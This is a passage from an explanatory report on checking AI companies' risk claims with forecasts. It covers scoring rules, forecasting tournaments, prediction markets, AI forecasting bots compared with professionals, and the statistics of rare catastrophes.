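| 10% | 0.170 | 0.545 |
| 20% (honest) | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |

If a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance of happening, reporting 50% adds 0.09 to her expected penalty under the Brier score, more than twice the 0.04 added by reporting 0%. The score barely penalizes small lies, since reporting 19% adds only 0.0001.

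The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they score confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of 0% gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score. The logarithmic rule therefore seems better suited to small risks, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% can determine whether a safeguard is worth buying.

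But the logarithmic rule also encourages people to avoid extreme probabilities, because a single miss can ruin a forecaster's record. In a survey of people who build forecasting bots, limiting how high or low a forecast could go was the habit that best distinguished the more successful winners, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by Metaculus and others. Such limits are sensible for elections and company results, but a forecaster who never goes below 1% cannot report that a catastrophe has a 0.01% chance.

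### When honesty stops paying

A proper scoring rule works only if the forecaster cares solely about the expected score. A contest with one prize breaks this condition.

Suppose ten people each believe that an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the best Brier score on that question wins $10,000, with ties splitting the money equally. If everyone reports 20%, each gets $1,000. If one of them reports 19% instead, she wins the whole prize if the event doesn't happen. She thinks that has an 80% chance, so she expects to win $8,000 on average, although her expected Brier score is slightly worse.

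Her rivals can undercut her with 18%, then 17%, until everyone is at 0%. Then anyone who reports a higher number than the rest wins the whole prize if the event happens, and that chance is worth $2,000 on average. The contest can settle with eight people at 0% and two at 100%. Their average is still 20%, but none of the ten reports what they believe. Luck matters less in contests with many questions, though a forecaster who can't win on skill still has a reason to gamble.

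Paying every forecaster by score avoids this problem. If the payment is $1,000 × (1 − Brier score), a forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance of happening expects to earn $840 by reporting 20%, and ten cents less by reporting 19%.

Forecasters can also gain by choosing their questions. Predictable events earn better Brier scores, so anyone ranked by average score has an incentive to answer only easy questions. An AI company that chose its own questions could build an excellent record by predicting that its models would not do things everyone already considered unlikely.

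Metaculus compares forecasters with others who answered the same question and ranks them by total rather than average score. In its spring 2026 contest for AI forecasting bots, two bots had top-five average scores but answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus placed them 41st and 21st, since they might have been lucky on the few they answered.

Outside interests are harder to deal with. Suppose a company pays a penalty of s dollars times its Brier score, but also loses b dollars times the probability r that it reports, because alarming figures put off customers. Adding the two costs and finding the lowest total gives

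r = p − b/(2s)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each percentage point of reported risk costs the company $10,000 in sales, so b is $1 million. If s is $10 million, the company will report a 20% risk as 15%. Limiting the understatement to one percentage point requires an s of $50 million, fifty times b, and few companies would agree to a penalty that large.

Readers who know both sums could add the missing percentage points back, but this fails for small risks, because even with the $50 million penalty the company would report every risk below 1% as zero. The logarithmic score handles small risks much better. With s at only $1 million, the company would report a risk of 0.1% as about 0.05%, and it would report zero only if it believed the risk was zero. The formula can therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty, although a real penalty would need an upper limit.

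### The intelligence tournaments

The forecasts in the rounding study came from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2011 to find out which methods best predict geopolitical events. Research teams recruited volunteers, combined their probabilities and competed on the same questions. Because IARPA set the questions and the rules for resolving them, no team could improve its record by choosing easy questions.

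Philip Tetlock helped lead one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited more than 2,000 people. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

Part of the gain came from training. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to an online course of about an hour on common reasoning errors. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, found that the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Working in teams also helped. In the data on rounding, trained volunteers who worked in groups had an average Brier score 28% lower (better) than untrained volunteers who worked alone.

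The project also gave more weight to volunteers with good records, then moved the combined probability further from 50%. This last step makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence, like the two analysts who each had a separate reason to expect an attack.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that the best volunteers, the superforecasters, stayed accurate over several years, so their success was not simply luck. The volunteers as a whole were still somewhat overconfident. Friedman notes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time.

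Intelligence agencies adopted little of this for their main work. Friedman and Zeckhauser pointed out in 2014 that the competitions collected hundreds of thousands of forecasts, some from inside the agencies, but did not measure the accuracy of published estimates, which have many authors and go through long reviews. The agencies ran a classified prediction market for their staff but closed it in 2020. According to Friedman, the agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on accuracy because the data could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

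### Officials who were too sure

Friedman's 2025 study shows what can happen when people rarely see their scores. Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending four defence colleges. They made 63,130 judgments about whether statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

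Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.250. About one in six did worse than the expected score from guessing probabilities at random.

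The officials had useful knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excess certainty cancelled out its benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every judgment. They were also too certain when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

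The officials were also too ready to believe whatever a question suggested. Friedman asked some of them whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities they gave for such pairs should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. An evaluator who asks only "Is this model safe?" might therefore get a more reassuring answer than one who asks "Is this model dangerous?"

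A proper scoring rule would not have solved the officials' problem by itself. Under such a rule, someone who believes a statement is 90% likely to be true should report 90%. But if such statements are true 57% of the time, reporting 90% gives an average Brier score of 0.354, which is worse than the 0.245 from reporting 57%. Forecasters need to see results like these to correct themselves.

Friedman had a random group of officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and look at a graph of the results, which took an average of two minutes. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read it. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. However, 0.274 is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted.

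These results seem to contradict the Canadian study, in which intelligence analysts were underconfident. The Canadian forecasts came from finished reports, while Friedman measured quick answers to surveys. Writing and reviewing a report may make analysts more cautious. An AI company's risk rating also goes through drafts and reviews, so in this respect the Canadian study may be the better comparison. But company staff whose forecasts have never been scored could easily share the officials' overconfidence.

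Readers also can't apply Friedman's correction directly to AI catastrophes. His statements were true fairly often, so they don't show how to adjust a 0.1% estimate of something that has never happened.

### Paying for accuracy through a market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 20 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects to gain 10 cents on each one. Buying them pushes the price up, so the price moves towards what informed traders believe. Nobody has to calculate a score, because people who are wrong lose money to those who are right.

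Market prices are hard to beat. ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people, shows forecasters the market price on some of its questions. According to *The copier line*, a critique of the test, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. *Comparative Evaluation of Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market* (2018), by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, found that the intelligence agencies' internal market was more accurate than the probabilities readers inferred from the agencies' reports.

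A thinly traded market gives people little reason to do research. Suppose the price rises steadily from 20 to 30 cents as our trader buys 1,000 contracts. She pays 25 cents on average, so if she is right about the 30% chance, her expected profit is $50. That would not pay for even a day's research into a lab's security. A company that disliked the higher price could also push it back down to 20 cents at an expected cost of only about $50.

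A sponsor can make accurate forecasts pay better by subsidizing a prediction market. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automatic trader that rewards people according to how much they improve the market's logarithmic score. For example, the sponsor of a yes-or-no market that opens at 50% could cap its loss at about $69,000. Someone who correctly moved the price from 20% to 30% would then expect to make about $2,800. A government or insurer could afford to subsidize markets of this size for a few important questions about AI.

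A lab employee who has seen unpublished test results can make a prediction market's price more accurate by trading on them, but outsiders who keep losing to employees will stop trading. The employee also has a reason to keep the results secret until they have traded, and may be able to decide the outcome, for instance by delaying a release. A market on whether someone will publish a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would effectively pay people to write one. It would be safer to bet on the results of a scheduled test and ban the people running it from trading.

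Markets also need subjects that interest traders. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets cover only a few popular questions and that people constantly try to exploit the wording of the resolution rules. Few traders are likely to bet on how a company's monitoring performs against 200 sabotage attempts.

### Forecasts about AI that someone has scored

Forecasters have already published and scored many predictions about AI. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people what would happen in AI during 2025, including what risk levels OpenAI would assign to its own models, and 421 responded. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

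| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level from medium to high | 30% chance | Yes |
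| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level from low to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level from medium to high | 40% chance | Void |

The forecasts of test scores were good except on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where they were too low. Some forecasters had expected labs to avoid reporting high hacking scores because those would attract scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks this is one reason for the error.

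The forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels did worse. The three that resolved averaged a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to say much about anyone's skill. The biology forecast was the clearest miss. Many forecasters doubted that a model would soon give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

The persuasion question could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. Any question that depends on a company's own classification has this weakness. Forecasters were predicting what OpenAI would announce, which may differ from how dangerous its models were, and OpenAI could change the categories after the forecasts were in.

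Older forecasts of AI progress had mixed results. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus. By June 2023, when Prieto (2023) reviewed them, 69 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that about 70% of the final forecasts did better than a maximally uncertain one. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

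Forecasters with good records in geopolitics did not always forecast AI well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. But the superforecasters did much worse than the experts on AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while the experts gave it 24.6%.

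One of those benchmarks was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. As single forecasts, these get Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, and logarithmic scores of 3.8 and 2.5. Both groups were badly wrong, but the logarithmic scores show more clearly that the superforecasters did worse.

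More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September of that year. The forecast from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054, but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

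Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been more accurate than most, and only slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress. Many of their statements were not formal forecasts, so nobody can score them exactly. Still, people inside the companies may know things that would improve public forecasts, so it is a pity that their risk reports contain so few forecasts.

All these forecasts concern what models can do or what companies will announce, so they give no direct evidence on whether anyone can forecast how often models cause harm. But because the forecasters gave figures and dates, their forecasts revealed a consistent error.

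### Could AI forecasters make checking cheap?

Until recently, a second opinion from skilled forecasters was expensive. Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. If an AI forecaster were accurate enough, it could examine every claim in a risk report for much less.

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared teams of AI bots with teams of ten professional forecasters. In the 2026 comparisons, both sides gave probabilities for the same questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. A negative score means the bots did worse.

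| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported a summer result far too close to show that either team was better. The spring score came from 99 questions and had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could also have had a modest lead then. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

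Other contests had similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were being compared with outdated superforecaster predictions from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts. Metaculus' comparison avoids this problem because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

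Anyone using AI forecasters should choose them by their past records, before seeing their judgments of the report in question. The summer score of −0.26 was for the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so using more bots does not make up for using worse ones.

Some organisations already publish AI forecasts next to human ones. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, presents probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies' systems alongside probabilities from experts and the Metaculus community. An AI evaluator could publish similar comparisons for AI risk.

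Such a check would be inexpensive but not fully independent, because many bots run on models from the companies that the risk reports are about. In the spring, Metaculus's best in-house bot used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the next best used a version of Claude. Relying on a bot that runs on Claude to forecast Claude's risks has an obvious weakness. Bots built on the same few models may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them could be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who had worked separately.

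AI forecasters also need clear questions. Metaculus gives its bots the exact resolution rules along with recent news. A bot could estimate the chance that Anthropic's index of AI capabilities rises by at least 15 points in a year, but not whether a risk is "very low but not negligible". Even on clear questions, AI forecasters' track record comes mostly from ordinary forecasts that resolve within months. Alexander notes that they have yet to prove they can answer conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Many safety questions are conditional, such as how much removing a filter would raise the risk of an attack.

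An AI forecaster that reads only public material can't account for what a company has redacted. An external reviewer could give the same forecaster the public and private versions of a risk report and ask it the same questions about each. If the public version led to a 20% forecast that the company had crossed a threshold and the private version led to 45%, the reviewer could publish both figures without revealing any of the redacted evidence.

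## How can forecasts of rare catastrophes be checked?

Forecasters can build a track record only on questions whose outcomes are known, and nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe. Until one happens, annual forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get almost the same Brier score. If one does happen, nobody might survive to compare the forecasts.

### How many quiet years it takes

Medical researchers have a similar problem when no patient in a drug trial suffers a feared side effect. They often use the rule of three. If n patients take the drug and none has the side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit u, which is the solution of

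(1 − u)^n = 0.05

The left-hand side is the chance that none of the n patients has the side effect if its true rate is u. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies both versions to years without a catastrophe.

| Annual risk is below | Quiet years needed, rule of three | Quiet years needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 29 |
| 1% | 300 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 |

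At 95% confidence, one year without a catastrophe shows only that the annual risk is below 95%, and ten such years show that it is below about 26%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 years, far longer than anyone will be running Claude Opus 4.6. These limits also assume that the risk stays the same from year to year.

Pooling several companies' experience helps a little. Ten companies could accumulate 300 company-years in 30 years, and if those passed without a catastrophe, that would put each company's annual risk below 1%. But this works only if their risks are equal and independent, and companies with similar models and safeguards probably share weaknesses. Even with each company's risk below 1%, the ten together could have nearly a 10% chance of a catastrophe every year.

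*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is, because the rule gives an upper limit and not an estimate. Likewise, ten years without a catastrophe would put the upper limit on annual risk at 26%, but would not be a reason to believe the risk is that high. Whether any events are recorded also depends on how hard people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. Anthropic took almost a year to discover that its filters were not running on contractors' conversations, so an AI company may have had incidents in a year when it recorded none.

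Years without a catastrophe are also poor evidence for choosing between two forecasters. If one puts the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 1%, a year without one favours the first forecaster by only 1.009 to one. It would take about 77 such years to favour the first by two to one. A single catastrophe would favour the second by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

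### When nobody can pay the winner

In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) describes a firm that asks an expert how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. The firm will pay for accuracy at the end of the quarter, but it can't pay if it has failed. The expert therefore has a strong incentive to report zero, whatever the true risk. Lehmann thinks rewards for forecasting a global catastrophe have much the same problem.

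The Brier score shows why. If a forecaster believes the risk is p, reports r and cares about the score only if the catastrophe does not happen, the expected penalty is

(1 − p) × r²

This is lowest at r = 0 for every value of p below 1. A scoring rule that normally rewards honesty now rewards reassurance.

A bet on catastrophe could work in theory if the sceptic paid the worried forecaster in advance. The sceptic could hand over $100 now, and the forecaster would repay slightly more in a year if the world still existed. Ignoring ordinary interest, the fair repayment would be $101.01 for a 1% risk and $100.10 for a 0.1% risk. Interest rates vary between borrowers by much more than the gap between these repayments, so the terms people accepted would depend more on their finances than on their views about AI.

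Forecasts of human extinction are the hardest to check, because nobody would be left to see that they had come true. Most of the disasters in evaluation reports, such as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, would leave plenty of people to check the forecast.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

Suppose an evaluator correctly estimates a 20% chance of a serious incident next year. The company responds with a filter that cuts the chance to 2%, and no incident occurs. The evaluator gets a Brier score of 0.04, while a rival who said 2% without testing anything gets 0.0004. The rival's score is a hundred times better, although the 2% figure was right only because the company acted on the evaluator's forecast.

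Sometimes no forecast can be right. Suppose the company adds the filter only if the evaluator's forecast is above 10%. Any forecast above 10% lowers the true chance to 2%, and any other forecast leaves it at 20%. An evaluator that cared only about its score would forecast 11%, just high enough to trigger the filter, even though the true chance would then be 2%.

When a warning leads to safeguards and no catastrophe follows, the safeguards may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. After programmers spent years fixing the year-2000 bug and little went wrong, some people concluded that the threat had been exaggerated. The same ambiguity lets an evaluator who raised a false alarm claim that the warning worked.

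### Conditional forecasts

The evaluator can avoid the contradiction by giving two forecasts, 20% without the filter and 2% with it. If the company adds the filter, the 2% forecast can be scored and the 20% forecast becomes void. This is fairer to the evaluator, but nobody will find out whether the 20% forecast, which was the warning, was right. A company could exploit this by making bold claims about what would happen if it removed a safeguard it intends to keep.

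The difference between two conditional forecasts may also fail to show the safeguard's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use the example of COVID-19 mask mandates. Governments were more likely to impose a mandate when many people were dying, so a forecaster could reasonably predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even while believing that masks save lives. Similarly, companies may add filters mainly to their most dangerous models. Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to imagine that a government adopts the policy immediately and nothing else changes. This isolates the policy's effect, but the imagined situation never occurs, so nobody can score the answer against a real outcome.

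Researchers can use an experiment to create both of the conditions a forecast covers. For example, they could randomly assign testers to attack a model with its filter on or off, then score the forecasts for both groups. They cannot create a catastrophe to check forecasts in the same way.

### The existential-risk tournament

The largest attempt to get careful forecasts of rare catastrophes is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They answered 172 questions, explained their reasoning, and earned money for accuracy and for persuading others.

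According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. The experts were not representative of their fields. According to a commenter on the announcement who quotes the full report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

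Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts only for the long run, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

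In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel about AI catastrophes. Its paper, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The figures for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. By then people should know which scenario was closer to the truth, but they still won't be able to score the forecasts for 2100.

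### Forecasts about AI and epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of a narrower danger. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The table gives the median expert's answers.

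| Condition | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, companies would keep their models' weights private and block jailbreaks, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the AI had added.

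Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The capability forecast was badly wrong, but the risk forecast was still usable because it was conditional on the capability. Anyone who still accepts both risk figures should now have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

In a later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts about a similar event in 2028, and the median forecast was again 0.3%. Many of the respondents may have been different people, and the event also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it suggests that forecasters may take a test less seriously once a model has passed it.

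The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Researchers randomly gave some of the novices access to AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet. The table shows the share of novices the forecasters expected to complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
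| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters who had underestimated how soon AI would pass a virology test later overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. But only about five people succeeded in one group of the laboratory trial and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

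When 65 of the forecasters saw the result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also said how they would react to later trials. For example, the median estimate would be 0.7% if AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. Researchers can therefore check whether forecasters respond to new evidence as they said they would, without waiting for an epidemic.

### Scoring nearer events

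Organisers can score forecasts of test results, smaller incidents and safeguard failures without waiting for a catastrophe. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. This question is much more likely than the one about catastrophe to leave some forecasters with poor scores.

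A nearer event is useful only if it bears on the distant one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a measure of this:

evidence ratio = gap between the average forecasts ÷ typical disagreement

Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters give catastrophe an average probability of 6% if a model escapes its developer's control by 2028 and 2% if none does. If their estimates typically differ by two percentage points within each case, the ratio of the four-point gap to that disagreement is 2. The ratio would be about zero for an unrelated event, such as the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series. A useful event also has to be likely enough to be worth watching for. But the ratio measures only what forecasters believe about the connection between the event and catastrophe, and a group of like-minded people would get a high ratio because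 they disagree so little.

There is only weak evidence that people who forecast short-term events accurately also forecast catastrophes accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, even though such a formula would miss any catastrophe that occurred. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

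A company can game checks based on nearer events by choosing easy events, training its model for the test or not looking for incidents. The wording of a question can also determine whether an event counts. The 2026 survey asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released them, so the suspension correctly did not count under the question's rules, but someone using the question to track government intervention would have missed a major case.

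### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed, divides forecasters with good records into two teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best strategy is to look for it too. Organisers can score the answers the same day, even if the question is about the next century.

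Karger and colleagues tested a version of this with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast outcomes such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They told a third group that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the random-draw group. The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates.

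Lehmann points out that the participants predicted the forecasts of a separate expert panel, whereas the method calls for teams that predict each other's forecasts. Participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, and the superforecasters had a reason to be accurate because their questions would soon have answers. Neither condition would necessarily hold for a question about extinction. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honesty without checking the truth and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for policy or business.

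Teams can also agree on an answer without researching it. If they are rewarded only for agreeing, they do equally well whether they all research the question and say 500 million deaths or all skip the research and say zero. Karger and colleagues suggest including people known to work hard, since the others then have to work hard to match their answers. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, which organisers can make harder by keeping the teams anonymous.

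Private information is a bigger problem for AI. Suppose a lab employee knows about an unpublished safeguard failure and believes the risk is 5%, but expects the other team to say 1%. She gets the best score by saying 1%. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But even a very large group of outsiders has almost no chance of discovering a well-kept company secret.

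In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This could mean that the risks are lower than the average forecast, or that people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

### Leaving the verdict to a later panel

Forecasters can also predict what a panel will conclude in a few years, when it has more evidence. One question in the 2022 tournament, for example, depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. An AI company could forecast whether five outside experts with access to its logs will decide in 2030 that a safeguard it used in 2026 had a serious flaw.

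A panel can assess warnings that worked, which ordinary scoring cannot. It could examine the evidence behind the 20% forecast, test the old model without the filter and judge whether the warning was reasonable. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty even if there is only some chance of a check, so the panel could pick one claim in ten at random instead of examining them all. The selection has to be random, because experts may have a reason to lie if checking depends on the outcome. The bankrupt firm's expert, for example, knew the firm would check the forecast only if it stayed in business.

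Forecasters will predict the panel's opinions, which may differ from the truth. A company that helps choose the members or decides which logs to keep can influence the verdict. California requires large developers to keep unredacted safety documents for only five years, so a panel judging a 2026 report in 2032 might find that the company had legally deleted them. Panel members will also know that no catastrophe happened, which may make an old warning seem less reasonable than it was. They could reduce this problem by judging the evidence from 2026 before reading about what followed.

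### Should some risks have no number?

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, as in a game of dice, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Many people would class an unprecedented AI catastrophe as uncertainty and refuse to give it a single probability.

The surveys give this view some support. Among the 77 forecasters, the middle half of the estimates for the 2028 outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Commenters on the 2022 tournament's results discuss a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. Answers that depend this heavily on the form of the question are not much like measurements. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, but another commenter objected that nobody had measured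 by how much.

A forecaster who won't give a single number can still give a range. If the range is for a quantity, such as the number of incidents next year, one result is enough to score it. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) uses a proper scoring rule called the S-score to do this. In a common version of such a rule, a company that is 95% sure there will be no more than 20 incidents gets a penalty of 0.5 if there are 10, but 9.5 if there are 30. The rule therefore penalizes the company for setting its limit too low and, less heavily, for setting it needlessly high.

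A range for the probability of a single catastrophe is much harder to check. Whether the range is 0.01% to 1% or 0.5% to 3%, the most likely result next year is that nothing happens. This part of the objection is correct, and a scoring formula can't solve the problem. Readers can still check whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent with each other. In the biology study, for example, an overall risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% if AI passes the test are consistent only if the chance of passing is at most 20%. Medians from a group need not satisfy this limit exactly, but one company's estimates should.

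A company that refuses to give a number is still making a judgment. If it declines the $10 million safeguard from the earlier example, it is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 0.1%. If its staff cannot tell 0.01% from 1%, they also have no basis for choosing between "very low" and "low".

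## Which reporting rules would make AI risk claims checkable?

Under most proposals for improving evaluation reports, companies would publish details that a verbal rating leaves out, such as how the testers ran the model and what result would have changed the verdict. Few proposals include publishing a probability of catastrophe. They differ in how much the writer must commit to, which is easiest to see by applying them all to one claim.

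The NeurIPS proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues gives an invented example. A company claims that its model, Frontier-7B, does not exceed a danger threshold called "medium uplift" for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company gave the model 2,400 prompts and had a panel of AI judges grade the answers. If the company reports only this, the claim is almost impossible to contradict, because readers don't know what score would count as medium uplift or how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers.

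### Stating the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. The list would be part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. For a model that already exists, the main assumptions are that the developer has thought of every important threat, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for real harm, and that the testers got the model to perform at its best.

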